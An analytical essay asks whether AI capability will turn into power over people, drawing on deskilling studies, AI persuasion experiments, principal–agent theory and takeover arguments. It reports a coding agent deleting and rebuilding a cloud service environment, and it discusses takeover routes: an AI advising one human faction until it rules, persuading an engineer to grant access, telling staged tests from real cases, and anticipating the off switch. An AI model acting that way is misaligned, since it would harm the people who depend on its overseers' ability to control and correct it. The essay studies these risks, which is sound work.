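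*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial in which thirteen endoscopists performed 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI assistance. The researchers measured the share of examinations that found a growth of at least five millimetres. Among the seven less experienced doctors, this share rose from 31.9% before AI to 39.5% with it, and was 36.3% after its removal. Among the six experienced doctors, it was 28.3% before, 26.7% with AI and 27.2% after. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's final rate differed significantly from its initial rate.

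The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients when the researchers measured their unassisted work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may therefore be temporary. Their trial could also have missed a real loss, because the confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall of about five points, almost as large as the Polish one. In a third study, unassisted detection rates held up over three years of AI use, and *Endoscopy* published an editorial about it titled *Long-term learning and not deskilling*. But doctors can improve through ordinary practice in that time, which could hide some deskilling.

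Randomised experiments avoid these problems because researchers assign AI access at random. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students different kinds of help with mathematics practice. Students with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot did 48% better in practice than students without one, but 17% worse in a later exam without AI. A version that gave hints instead of answers removed most of the harm. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026) had 52 programmers learn an unfamiliar software library. Those with an AI assistant scored 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without. Both experiments measured how well people learned new skills, not whether they lost old ones. AI may hinder learning more or less easily than it erodes existing skills, but nobody has tested both in the same way.

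The difference between Go players and these students is probably in how they used the machine. Go professionals use a program to learn because they then have to play without it, while the students let it do the exercise for them.

### When the human part stops adding anything

People can also keep up by always working with a machine. Kasparov promoted this idea in 1998, a year after he lost to Deep Blue, with a form of chess in which each player could consult a computer. He drew his first such match 3–3 against Veselin Topalov, whom he had beaten 4–0 a month earlier without computers. In 2005 two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won an online tournament open to any combination of people and machines. They used three ordinary computers and defeated teams that included grandmasters. Kasparov concluded that a good method of working with the machines had mattered more than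 chess talent or computing power.

That advantage lasted about a decade. By the late 2010s, engines could win such tournaments without human help. In correspondence chess, where players may consult engines for days over a single move, nearly every game in recent world championship finals has ended in a draw.

A simple calculation shows why the human contribution can disappear although the person has not got any worse. Suppose that a machine gives the right answer with probability m. When it is wrong, the person corrects it with probability c. When it is right, the person spoils the answer with probability s. The team is then right with probability

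m + (1 − m)c − ms

The person therefore improves the result only if

c/s > m/(1 − m)

A person checking a machine's answers might correct half of its mistakes and spoil 2% of its good answers. If the machine is right 90% of the time, the two together are right 93.2% of the time. If the machine improves to 99%, the same person lowers the result to 97.5%. To improve on a machine that is right 99% of the time, a person must be more than 99 times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. This calculation treats all mistakes as equal, though, and a person who spoils many trivial answers may still be worth having if they prevent one disaster.

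Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the better of the two working alone. Teams did better than either member alone when the person was better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. They also did relatively better at creating things than at making decisions. The AI systems in those experiments are now very old, so the averages are weak evidence about current teams. But if teams still do worse than the AI alone when the AI is better, there will be fewer tasks on which adding a person helps as AI improves.

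Later medical trials fit the pattern reasonably well. Sánchez describes one in which doctors diagnosed written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be chance, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors with access could have used GPT-4's better answers but often didn't. The written cases favoured GPT-4, because somebody had already questioned and examined the patient and picked out what mattered. Ethan Goh, who led that trial, ran another with colleagues in 2025 on how to treat patients. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than those without it, perhaps because they had learned to use its advice or because the task suited them better, but they did only about as well as GPT-4 alone.

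People are also poor at catching the machine's mistakes, which is part of a supervisor's job. Sánchez reports that people read mammograms much less accurately when the AI made a wrong suggestion, and that erroneous advice misled even doctors trained in AI. Most of this evidence comes from single studies or laboratory exercises, so the size of the effect in hospitals is uncertain.

The strongest result for cooperation between people and AI comes from breast screening. In a Swedish trial of 105,934 women, radiologists with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading by two radiologists, and their reading workload fell by 44%. The AI helped decide which images needed a second reader, so radiologists focused on the images where their attention was most likely to matter. The trial had no group in which AI worked alone, so we can't tell from it how much the radiologists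 added.

### When a machine is still a limb

Anyone who has a machine can do at least as well as the machine by accepting whatever it produces. Assisted human ability therefore need never fall behind, and in this sense Butler's reply completely refutes the third premise. But if people keep up only by accepting the machine's answers, they contribute only the request, and if they checked each answer, they would lose the machine's advantage in speed.

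People may contribute nothing to a tool's work and still control it. The owner of a pocket calculator adds nothing to its arithmetic, but she decides which sum to do and can check the answer on another calculator. The tool replaces her skill while still helping her do what she wants. A system replaces her judgement when it also decides what is worth doing, or when she cannot tell whether it has done what she wanted. Butler's examples of an umbrella, a watch and a railway train don't raise this difficulty because their users can soon tell when something has gone wrong, as a passenger on the wrong train does.

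People can take much longer to discover that an AI system works poorly than that a simpler tool does. Sánchez describes a system that screens people with diabetes for eye disease without a specialist looking at the images. In a trial with 900 people, it detected the disease in 87.2% of those who had it and correctly cleared 90.7% of those who did not. People chose the system's purpose and measured how well it served that purpose, so it is still a limb in Butler's sense. Another system, which hospitals used to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, was much less useful. In a test by outside researchers, it gave a patient with sepsis a higher risk score than a patient without it only 63% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The doctors who used it every day could overrule any single warning, but they did not discover that the warnings as a whole were poor until a separate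 study showed it.

Butler's reply therefore works only while people choose the goal and can check the results independently. They also need to be able to refuse the machine's help, which requires either another machine or people who can still do the work. The Polish endoscopists could go back to working unaided, even if they were somewhat worse at it, but a hospital whose doctors had never learned to find adenomas themselves would not have that option. This makes the experiments with students and programmers more worrying than the colonoscopy studies. A profession can lose a skill without anyone forgetting it if the experienced members retire and the new ones never learn it.

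Even when all this holds, a limb serves the person it is attached to. Butler saw that if machines are limbs, the rich have far more of them than the poor, and he called the Rothschilds, the banking family, the most astonishing organisms the world had ever seen. A rich man could attach part of a steamship to himself and travel to England whenever he liked, while a poor man's legs kept him near home. Some people with machines could therefore keep up with them while most of the others fell behind both the machines and the people who kept up.

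## Whether greater capability brings greater power

People who fall behind machines, or behind other people who have machines, do not automatically lose power to them. Power is the ability to bring about outcomes even when others resist, and many very capable people have little of it. Physics professors do not govern countries, and generals take orders from politicians who could not plan a battle. Defenders of the fourth premise, that the more capable side gains control, therefore have to give a reason to think that capability brings power. They usually start with a comparison to apes.

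### The gorilla analogy

Other animals have stronger muscles and sharper claws, but people have cleverer brains, and Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, credits those brains with humanity's dominant position. The fate of gorillas now depends more on people than on gorillas. In the Virunga range in central Africa, the number of mountain gorillas fell to about 250 by 1981 as people hunted them and cleared the forest, and recovered to about 600 by 2016 as people protected them. Bostrom argues that the fate of people would likewise come to depend on a machine that surpassed them in general intelligence.

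Stuart Russell's *If We Succeed* (2022) argues that intelligence gives people power over other species, and that because people will build machines of superhuman intelligence, they will have to keep power forever over things more powerful than themselves. Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, calls this the gorilla problem. He told the NZ Herald that gorillas have "essentially no future beyond that which we deign to allow".

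Superiority in one ability can bring no power at all. Pocket calculators far surpass people at arithmetic and have not taken over the world. People often cite this as a reason not to worry about AI. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019), Russell lists it among the arguments that hardly merit refutation, and it is a poor argument against worrying about general AI. But his own example also shows that one superior ability may not bring power. He thinks chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people, and it has not helped them. The gorilla analogy therefore depends on which human ability put the gorillas at our mercy.

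### Brains or culture

Transpolitica's *The Control Problem* gives three reasons why people are not overwhelmed by gorillas, elephants or tigers: technology, strength of numbers and cunning. Of these, only cunning is a trait of the individual brain. Human brains reached roughly their modern size about 300,000 years ago, but for most of the time since then people lived in small bands and had little effect on most other species. Something besides the brain must have changed for people to become as powerful as they are now.

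The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that humans became dominant through cumulative culture and cooperation in large groups. One of his examples is the expedition of Robert Burke and William Wills, who ran out of food in the Australian interior in 1861. The Yandruwandha people lived there comfortably, partly on a fern called nardoo. Burke and Wills ate it too, but they had not learned the whole method of preparing it, which removes a substance that destroys vitamin B1. They grew weaker even though they were eating, and both died. Their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in. The explorers were presumably as intelligent as the Yandruwandha, but they lacked the knowledge that many generations had built up, and intelligence could not replace it.

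Henrich also cites an experiment in which researchers gave the same set of problems to 105 two-year-old children, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The children did no better than the chimpanzees on problems about space, quantity and cause, but they scored about twice as high on social tasks such as copying a solution. Adults would beat chimpanzees at all of these tasks, which Henrich attributes to the years of culture adults have had.

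Individual brains still matter. Gorillas also live in groups and learn from each other, but they have never accumulated much knowledge, so some difference in brains probably made cumulative culture possible. The disagreement is about whether individual intelligence or culture contributed more to human power after that, and the answer affects which machines people should worry about. A single machine somewhat cleverer than any person is already dangerous if individual intelligence brings power. But if power comes from culture, even a brilliant machine might be as helpless on its own as Burke and Wills were, and people should worry more about large numbers of machines that share what they know.

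Current AI systems fit Henrich's account better than Bostrom's. They learned most of what they know from human writing instead of working it out, their skills can spread to new copies within hours, and they already work in teams of a thousand. Russell expects every general-purpose AI to have access to all of humanity's knowledge and skills, so no project would need a large team of specialists. People who reject the gorilla analogy because culture matters more than brains still face its conclusion, since machines may turn out to be better at culture than we are.

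There are reasons to doubt that greater capability will give machines power over people. A thousand copies of one model will probably produce fewer new ideas than a thousand different people, because the copies work alike, and they share the same mistakes. Machines also still depend on human manual work. People run the mines, chip factories and power stations, and an AI cut off from them would stop within minutes. Butler noticed in 1863 that machines would fare badly if humanity vanished, and this is still true, though less so as robots improve. People don't depend on gorillas in this way, and gorillas didn't design people. People do design AI, so, as Bostrom says, they get to make the first move.

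### Small forces that defeated empires

Differences in brains don't explain why one human society conquers another, so conquests are a useful test of what a smaller advantage can do. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo examined three of them in AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons, and conquered the Aztec capital two years later. Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, promised that he came in peace, and took the emperor hostage. Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about a thousand soldiers, seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal from enemies who sometimes had more cannons than he did.

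Kokotajlo argued that an AI could take over the world without first becoming stronger than the rest of the world combined. The three European commanders he used as examples had a tiny share of the world's resources, knew little about the places they invaded and quarrelled with their own side. Their technology was better, but not overwhelmingly. He doubts that 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment could have conquered Mexico, and he suspects they would have lacked the diplomatic and strategic cunning that the Europeans had gained from earlier conquests.

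Readers objected that Kokotajlo had given too little weight to smallpox. The disease killed the Inca emperor Huayna Capac before Pizarro arrived, and two of his sons then fought a civil war over the succession. In Mexico it struck during the war with the Spanish and wrecked the Aztec chain of command. Many African states had no better weapons than the Aztecs, but Europeans did not conquer most of Africa until the late nineteenth century, when they had quinine against malaria. Africans, unlike Native Americans, were already resistant to the diseases Europeans carried. Kokotajlo at first conceded that such conquests might require a period of chaos, but he withdrew the concession after reading three long histories.

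Kokotajlo's best evidence is Afonso, who had no help from an epidemic. But Afonso took ports rather than empires, and he failed to take Aden in 1513. Other expeditions did much worse. Pánfilo de Narváez, whom Cortés had defeated in 1520, marched into Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, and only four survived. They had the same European weapons and experience, but Florida had no rich, divided empire to exploit. Disease and division probably mattered more than Kokotajlo allows, at least in the Americas.

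Divisions among the local peoples mattered because they gave Cortés soldiers. By the final assault on the Aztec capital, he had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies, so Spaniards made up about 1% of the army. The Tlaxcalans and his other allies had their own reasons for wanting to destroy the Aztecs, and could reasonably have seen the campaign as their own war, with the Spaniards as useful helpers. Afterwards the Spaniards broke the treaties and ruled their allies as well as the Aztecs, though the Tlaxcalans kept some privileges.

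In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo describes military takeover as a diplomatic process. The invader persuades some people to obey, uses them to win a battle, and attracts more followers by winning. An AI might do the same by advising one human faction against another and ending up as the real ruler of the winners. This is much more plausible than a war between people and robots, because it requires only a modest advantage and some people who expect to benefit. The comparison is weaker because conquistadors, unlike an AI, could hold a sword and guard a hostage themselves. Also, the Aztecs had never met a Spaniard, whereas people have been building and testing AI systems for years.

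### How people direct those who know more

Less capable people direct more capable ones every day within a society. A board of part-time directors can dismiss a chief executive who knows the company far better than they do, and a patient can refuse an operation the surgeon recommends. In 1954 the US Atomic Energy Commission voted four to one to withhold the security clearance of J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs. The commission's only physicist cast the vote in his favor.

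Economists study such relationships as principal–agent problems. A principal, such as a patient, delegates work to an agent, such as a doctor, who knows more about it and may want something different. Delegation usually works, but the principal can lose something by knowing less. In *Physicians Treating Physicians* (2016), Erin Johnson and Marit Rehavi compared American mothers who were doctors with similar mothers who were not, and found that the doctors were about 10% less likely to have a caesarean section. Hospitals' financial incentives to perform the operation affected the other mothers' treatment but hardly affected the doctors'. The difference between the two groups is a rough measure of what patients lose by knowing less, a real loss that does not amount to obstetricians seizing control of their patients.

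A simple model explains why the loss stays small. Suppose that an agent can gain G by acting against the principal, that the principal finds out with probability p, and that being found out costs the agent L. A purely selfish agent stays loyal only if

pL > G

An executive who could gain $1 million by hiding losses, but would forfeit $5 million in future earnings if discovered, has a reason to be honest as long as the chance of discovery is above 20%. Paying executives in shares reduces the gain from dishonesty (G), because they lose money when the owners do. Auditors and ambitious rivals raise the chance of discovery (p), while courts and the threat of dismissal create the loss if caught (L).

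A growing gap in capability affects all three quantities. If the agent's work becomes so hard to follow that p falls to 1%, the penalty has to rise from $5 million to more than $100 million, which no executive could pay. A more capable agent can also gain more by cheating.

With AI systems, some of the usual remedies would weaken sooner than others. Shares and salaries work because executives want money, but it is unclear what a machine would want that people could give or withhold. Courts can fine or imprison a machine's owner, but not the machine itself. For now, software is easier to dismiss than a human employee because it has no contract or lawyer. Dismissal becomes harder once nobody else can do the work, as in a hospital whose doctors never learned to find adenomas themselves. Russell also expects a superintelligent machine to have anticipated the off switch and taken steps against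 it.

Rivals should last longest, because people can have one AI check another. But two copies of the same model may miss the same fault, and a person who understands neither machine cannot easily tell which is right when they disagree. Unlike a board overseeing an executive, a company can read everything an AI writes and run a thousand copies through staged temptations before giving any of them real work. This could make p higher for a machine than for a person, provided the machine cannot tell the staged cases from real ones.

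In the human examples, a weaker individual also directs a stronger one with the support of a society that is stronger than both, and this might not be true with machines. The surgeon is ahead of the patient only in medicine, and the patient has other surgeons, the courts and the police on her side. Oppenheimer could not have defeated the government of the United States, however much physics he knew. These examples are good evidence that people can direct a single very capable machine, or several, while people collectively remain ahead. They provide very little evidence about whether people could do so if machines collectively surpassed them.

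### Capability without power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor believe that people can prevent a reversal of control by deciding how much power machines get. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they call AI a normal technology like electricity and the internet, which transform societies but do not behave like a rival species. They divide intelligence into capability and power, and deny that greater capability inevitably brings greater power. Like Henrich, they attribute human power to tools more than to brains, and they see AI as another tool.

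Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want to stop capable systems from becoming powerful. *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, a commentary on their essay, explains that those who fear superintelligence assume a capable system will become powerful, and so concentrate on not losing control of it. According to a summary of *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor's methods include audits, monitoring, circuit breakers that halt a system when something goes wrong, and "least privilege", which means giving each system only the access its task requires. They expect a growing share of human work to consist of directing and controlling AI, as Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports, so nearly everyone would become a principal in principal–agent terms.

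In an interview with Yascha Mounk, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary* (2026), Narayanan predicts that the many bottlenecks between better AI and its effects on the world will take decades to clear, not months or years, which would give people time to respond.

The distinction between capability and power is sound: a calculator is better than people at arithmetic but has no power over them. It is much less certain that people will use this distinction to limit machines. The commentary argues that profit and the rivalry between the United States and China will push AI past the obstacles that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on. A company that gives its AI less authority than a competitor does may lose business. Delegation can also happen faster than they expect. Anthropic, for example, handed about a quarter of its research work to Claude within months, though under human supervision.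 AI companies are not typical, but mistakes in delegation would matter most there.

*Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that people turned to working with their brains when machines replaced muscles, and asks what would be left for them once machines replace brains too. Narayanan seems to accept that AI could take over most of the decisions that Tim Cook made as head of Apple, but he and Kapoor would answer that people would still supervise. A supervisor who makes none of the decisions, however, has power only if she can recognise a bad one and reverse it.

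Kapoor also argued in a Carnegie Endowment podcast that even capable systems cannot wield power in the real world until people and institutions make choices that let them. This is true but less reassuring than it sounds, because people can make those choices, as the Tlaxcalans did when Cortés needed them as allies. People can each have good reasons to rely on a more capable partner, but together their choices transfer power that nobody meant to give away.

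### Persuasion as a test

Persuasion is a good test of whether capability turns into power, because a machine that can persuade people can use their hands, money and special access instead of needing its own. Researchers have also measured how persuasive AI is and, separately, how much difference its persuasiveness makes outside the laboratory.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The human persuaders included winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours preparing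 and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows each group's effect on agreement compared with a chat unrelated to politics.

| Human persuaders | Change in agreement, points | AI's lead, points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

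The coaching let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They improved by about one point, which could be chance. None of the 275 human persuaders was reliably better than the AI.

Most of the advantage came from speed. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. When the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a debater, it did exactly as well as the coached debaters, so it is not obviously better at arguing. At full speed it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 12 when slowed down. That is about eight times as many as the coached debaters made, and it leaves people little time to think of an answer. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants could hardly tell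 when a persuader was giving them false information.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, while professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also found sizeable effects on both behaviour and opinions.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders had disappeared.

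Participants in such experiments have agreed to read what the AI writes, but most people outside them have not. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports an experiment closer to ordinary life, in which 3,160 people were given a chatbot to use for eight weeks. For one group, the chatbot covertly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. A second group had an unmodified chatbot, and a third had an unmodified chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation. The eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question, while the single open conversation moved it by 21. The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot make people take part in a debate.

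Evidence from elections points the same way, though less clearly. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that one campaign in the 2026 American midterms used chatbots to text voters and that only 1.7% of them replied. Campaigns also spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans did about 90% of that spending, yet Democrats beat the polls by about four points in key races. This comparison is weak evidence, because polls miss for many reasons and advertisements don't converse with voters as chatbots do. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, Simon (2026) thinks that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. He cites an estimate that, once a campaign has paid to reach people, AI costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods. A saving of that size would be useful to a campaign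 but would not overturn a political system.

So far, superhuman persuasion has brought AI very little power over public opinion, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view. It may bring more power to the people who own the AI. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that rich campaigns could buy the most persuasive systems, and that even if everyone had equal access, the companies that build these systems could still decide which positions their models will argue for. Small charities might also gain, since they could afford a skilled advocate for the first time.

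Control over an AI depends less on public opinion than on the few people who can change its permissions or switch it off. They talk to it all day as part of their jobs, so it already has their attention. No experiment has tested whether an AI could persuade such people to break their own rules, and *AI as Normal Technology* predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at persuading anyone to act against their own interests. The donations in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment, in which people gave part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, are a very mild case of acting against one's interests. But an AI would need to persuade someone to grant it access only once, and that person may change their mind too late to undo the harm. Save the Children still had the donations after about four and a half months, when the researchers could no longer detect any effect on people's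 willingness to donate.

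## What control is and how it could pass from people to machines

If an AI talked an engineer into granting it extra access, she would have given away a permission. Whether she or her company had also lost control depends on what control is. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) says that most writing on loss of control never defines the term. It defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them.

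### Setting and reaching goals

This definition starts from what people want done rather than from the resources they have, because a farmer with a huge harvest still goes hungry if he cannot cook. It excludes results that would have happened anyway, such as the sunrise, and results that depend on luck, such as winning a lottery. It also allows people to control a whole without controlling each part, as a shepherd moves a flock without directing every sheep. People could therefore stay in control of what matters to them without controlling every AI system. They could also lose that control even if every AI did what its user asked.

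Control always belongs to somebody, and it comes in levels. A delivery driver who skids off the road has lost control of his truck, but his company can send another one and still deliver the parcels. If he drives away and sells the parcels, he has full control of the truck, but the company has lost control of the delivery. Anyone who predicts that humanity will lose control therefore needs to say which people will lose it, and over which of their goals. Humanity has no central authority, but it does sometimes set a goal and reach it. When scientists found that chemicals called CFCs were thinning the ozone layer, governments agreed to ban them, and the layer has begun to recover.

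### How a capability gap strains control

Chin and colleagues argue that anyone in control needs four things: the ability to set and reset goals, a working loop of sensing, deciding and acting, a wide enough range of responses to cope with whatever happens, and parts that work towards the same end. A widening gap between machine and human capability makes each of these harder to keep.

People need to reset their goals when plans fail. A tourist stuck in traffic can save her holiday by booking a later flight, but only if there is one. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in 2024 that an AI assistant was handling two-thirds of its customer service chats, and it cut back on hiring. Service got worse, especially in unusual cases, and Klarna started recruiting people again. It could reverse its decision because plenty of people still knew how to do the job, but keeping such people trained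 and employed costs more the further machines surpass them.

A thermostat is a simple example of a control loop. It measures the temperature, decides whether the room is too cold, switches on the heating if it is, and measures again. People who supervise an AI do the same, but if its work is too long or too difficult to read, they see only a summary, which another AI may have written. Good decisions also require a model of the system being controlled, as the cyberneticians Roger Conant and Ross Ashby argued in 1970. People's model of a machine is likely to be worst where the machine is furthest ahead of them. They could still steer a machine they did not understand if they knew what result it was working towards, though they would have to be very sure what that result was. A chess player, for example, cannot predict a strong engine's next move but can confidently predict that it will win.

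Ashby called the third requirement requisite variety. A heater that copes with an ordinary winter may fail in a blizzard, because it has no response strong enough. Suppose that the world can produce D different disturbances, that the controller has R different responses, and that no response gives the same outcome for two different disturbances. The number of different outcomes is then at least

D/R

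A guard with four responses to twelve kinds of break-in will get at least three different outcomes, so he cannot always get the one he wants.

AI can create disturbances faster than institutions can respond to them. Chin and colleagues mention courts that receive AI-generated evidence and journals that receive mass-produced papers, which are easy to make but slow to check. A court that can check twenty documents a day keeps up when fifteen arrive. If AI triples the flow to forty-five, the backlog grows by twenty-five a day, however good the judges are. Rapid improvement also makes rules go out of date. If time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, the rate METR recently measured, a law that took two years to pass would come into force when horizons were about a hundred times longer than when drafting began.

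An organisation also needs the goals of its parts to fit its own. The American bank Wells Fargo rewarded staff for selling each customer more accounts, and employees opened accounts that customers had never requested. This is a principal–agent problem, and a more capable agent can find more such loopholes. The obvious remedy is to restrict what the agent may do, but this also makes it less able to cope with surprises. A driver who must follow a fixed route, for example, cannot detour around a flood. The more capable a machine is, the more its owner gives up by restricting it, and the greater the temptation to relax the rules.

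### Norbert Wiener's slow supervisors

People can also lose control of a machine that is no cleverer than they are. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) responded to people who dismissed Butler's prediction on the grounds that a machine can do only what its makers put into it and so always remains open to human interference. He noted that draughts programs that learned from past games could already beat their programmers after ten to twenty hours of training. He conceded that people might in principle understand any machine eventually, but argued that they could not prevent its actions if understanding it took longer than the machine took to act.

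His simplest example is a car, which may hit a wall before the driver can react to seeing it. At 100 kilometres an hour, a driver who takes a second and a half to react travels about 42 metres before touching the brake. In general, a supervisor can prevent harm only if

t_sense + t_decide + t_act < t_harm

The left side is the time the supervisor needs to complete the loop once, and t_harm is the time before the damage becomes irreversible.

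Wiener worried most that a machine's supervisor wouldn't know in time that something was wrong. He compared the supervisor to a patient with locomotor ataxia, who has healthy muscles but falls over because he can't sense the position of his body. An off switch doesn't help a supervisor who doesn't know when to press it. The owner of a bottle factory that runs for maximum output could go bankrupt from bottles he can't sell before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier. This can happen even if the factory isn't intelligent, as long as it makes bottles faster than the owner gets news of the market.

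This warning concerns speed of action, whereas Butler and Hawking's argument concerns speed of improvement. A machine could always act too fast for its supervisor even if its design never changed, while one that improved every week would be fairly easy to supervise if it waited for approval before each step. Wiener touches on improvement when he writes that people's understanding of their machines should keep pace with the machines' performance, but he does not compare the two rates. In practice, each kind of speed makes the other harder to manage, because rapid improvement makes supervisors' knowledge out of date and fast action leaves them no time to update it.

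People can partly make up for their slowness by deciding in advance. On 6 May 2010 automated trading helped push American share prices down by several per cent in a few minutes. An automatic rule at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then stopped trading in one important contract for five seconds, and prices began to recover. Nobody could have ordered that pause in time, but people had written the rule beforehand. Such rules work only against dangers people have foreseen. For processes too fast to interrupt, Wiener advised people to be quite sure that the purpose they put into the machine is what they really want, "and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

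### Losing control when no machine gains it

People can lose control of something without a machine gaining it, as when fake documents swamp a court and it loses control of its cases. Chin and colleagues argue that AI far below superintelligence can cause losses of this kind. In December 2025, for example, Amazon's coding agent Kiro deleted and rebuilt the software environment of one of the company's cloud services, causing an outage of about thirteen hours during which Amazon lost control of the service. Many organisations could suffer such losses at once, because three companies supplied about 88% of the language-model services that businesses were buying by late 2025.

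Machines can also direct people without people losing control. A driver who follows a satnav obeys a machine at every junction and arrives where she wanted to go. In a warehouse, software may tell workers which shelf to visit next, but the company's managers set the goals for both. Control is already reversed here at a low level, and the driver finds it convenient. The argument about control is alarming because, if it is right, machines will set the goals too. Neither outages nor obedient drivers are evidence of that, though people might respond to a run of AI failures by giving machines still more to do.

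### Three kinds of disempowerment

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales (2024), a philosopher at Oxford, distinguishes three ways that very powerful AI systems might disempower people. Domination is illegitimate power that gets people to do what they would not otherwise do. A basketball coach has power over the team but does not dominate the players, because they consent and the coach acts for their benefit. Incapacitation takes away people's ability to get food and shelter, form friendships and build a good life. Disenfranchisement takes away humanity's influence over how civilisation develops. Bales concludes that the most radical forms of disempowerment would require extremely powerful AI, and that the case for expecting such AI is speculative. He is writing about machines that seize power, but his categories are also useful for cases where people lose control without a seizure.

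A modern country cannot switch off its electricity grid without killing people. By Butler's reasoning, this proves that the country already serves the grid, but none of Bales's categories fits. The grid has no goals and gives no orders, so it does not dominate anyone. It lets people do far more than they could without it, although a long failure would quickly incapacitate them. They have lost the option of living without electricity, but they still decide where the power lines go and who pays for them. If an AI with goals of its own ran the grid, it could threaten to cut the power, and some philosophers would count that ability as domination even if the AI never used it. Dependence therefore gives great leverage to whoever controls what people depend on.

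Butler predicted that machines would keep people much as people keep horses and dogs. A well-treated dog has food, shelter and a vet, so it is not incapacitated, unless a good life for a dog includes choosing its own company. It is disenfranchised, because it has no influence over the society it lives in. Whether its owner also dominates it depends on what makes power illegitimate. Bales suggests that one factor is whether the holder could use the power against the interests of those under it. Even the kindest owner could sell the dog, and the dog cannot leave. By that standard, Butler's machines would dominate people as well as disenfranchise them, however kindly they ruled.

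*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, argues that deferring to an AI is not disempowering in itself, but becomes so if, for instance, it leaves people with a distorted picture of reality or with value judgements that are not really their own. Similarly, a ruler who signs whatever his advisers write has authority over everything but may decide nothing. If his advisers are honest, though, he may be getting exactly what he wants. We can test whether he is in control by seeing what happens when he changes his mind. If the next document changes too, he can still reset the goals and is in control. He is not in control if the document stays the same, or if the advisers choose what he hears so that he never changes his mind.

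The British monarchy lost most of its power in this way. A bill still needs royal assent to become law, but no monarch has refused it since Queen Anne in 1708. Ministers gradually took over the decisions, while the formality stayed in place. Voters eventually gained from this, because ministers answer to an elected Parliament. If machines wrote the documents, people could lose power altogether without anyone amending the constitution. Wiener thought something similar had happened under Roman slavery, when an enslaved Greek philosopher must often have controlled what his less intelligent master did. He concluded that complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together. That may be too pessimistic about machines, because their makers can at least try to choose their goals, which a slaveholder could not do with a slave.

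### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that humanity as a whole could end up like that ruler, even if no machine seeks power and each AI system follows its instructions. In their view, economies, cultures and governments serve people tolerably well partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy. A less visible but perhaps more important reason is that these systems cannot run without people, which will no longer be true once machines can do the work.

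In the economy, shops sell coffee to workers because workers have money, which they earn because somebody needs their labour. If AI does the same work better and more cheaply, firms that keep people on will lose business to firms that don't. People who expect this will spend less on training, which makes them even less competitive. Income then goes to the owners of AI, or to the AI systems themselves if they come to hold property, and companies produce for whoever can pay. Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome, relative disempowerment, in which people live comfortably on dividends or state payments but no longer steer the economy. They also describe a more extreme one, absolute disempowerment, in which AI businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and some people can no longer afford necessities.

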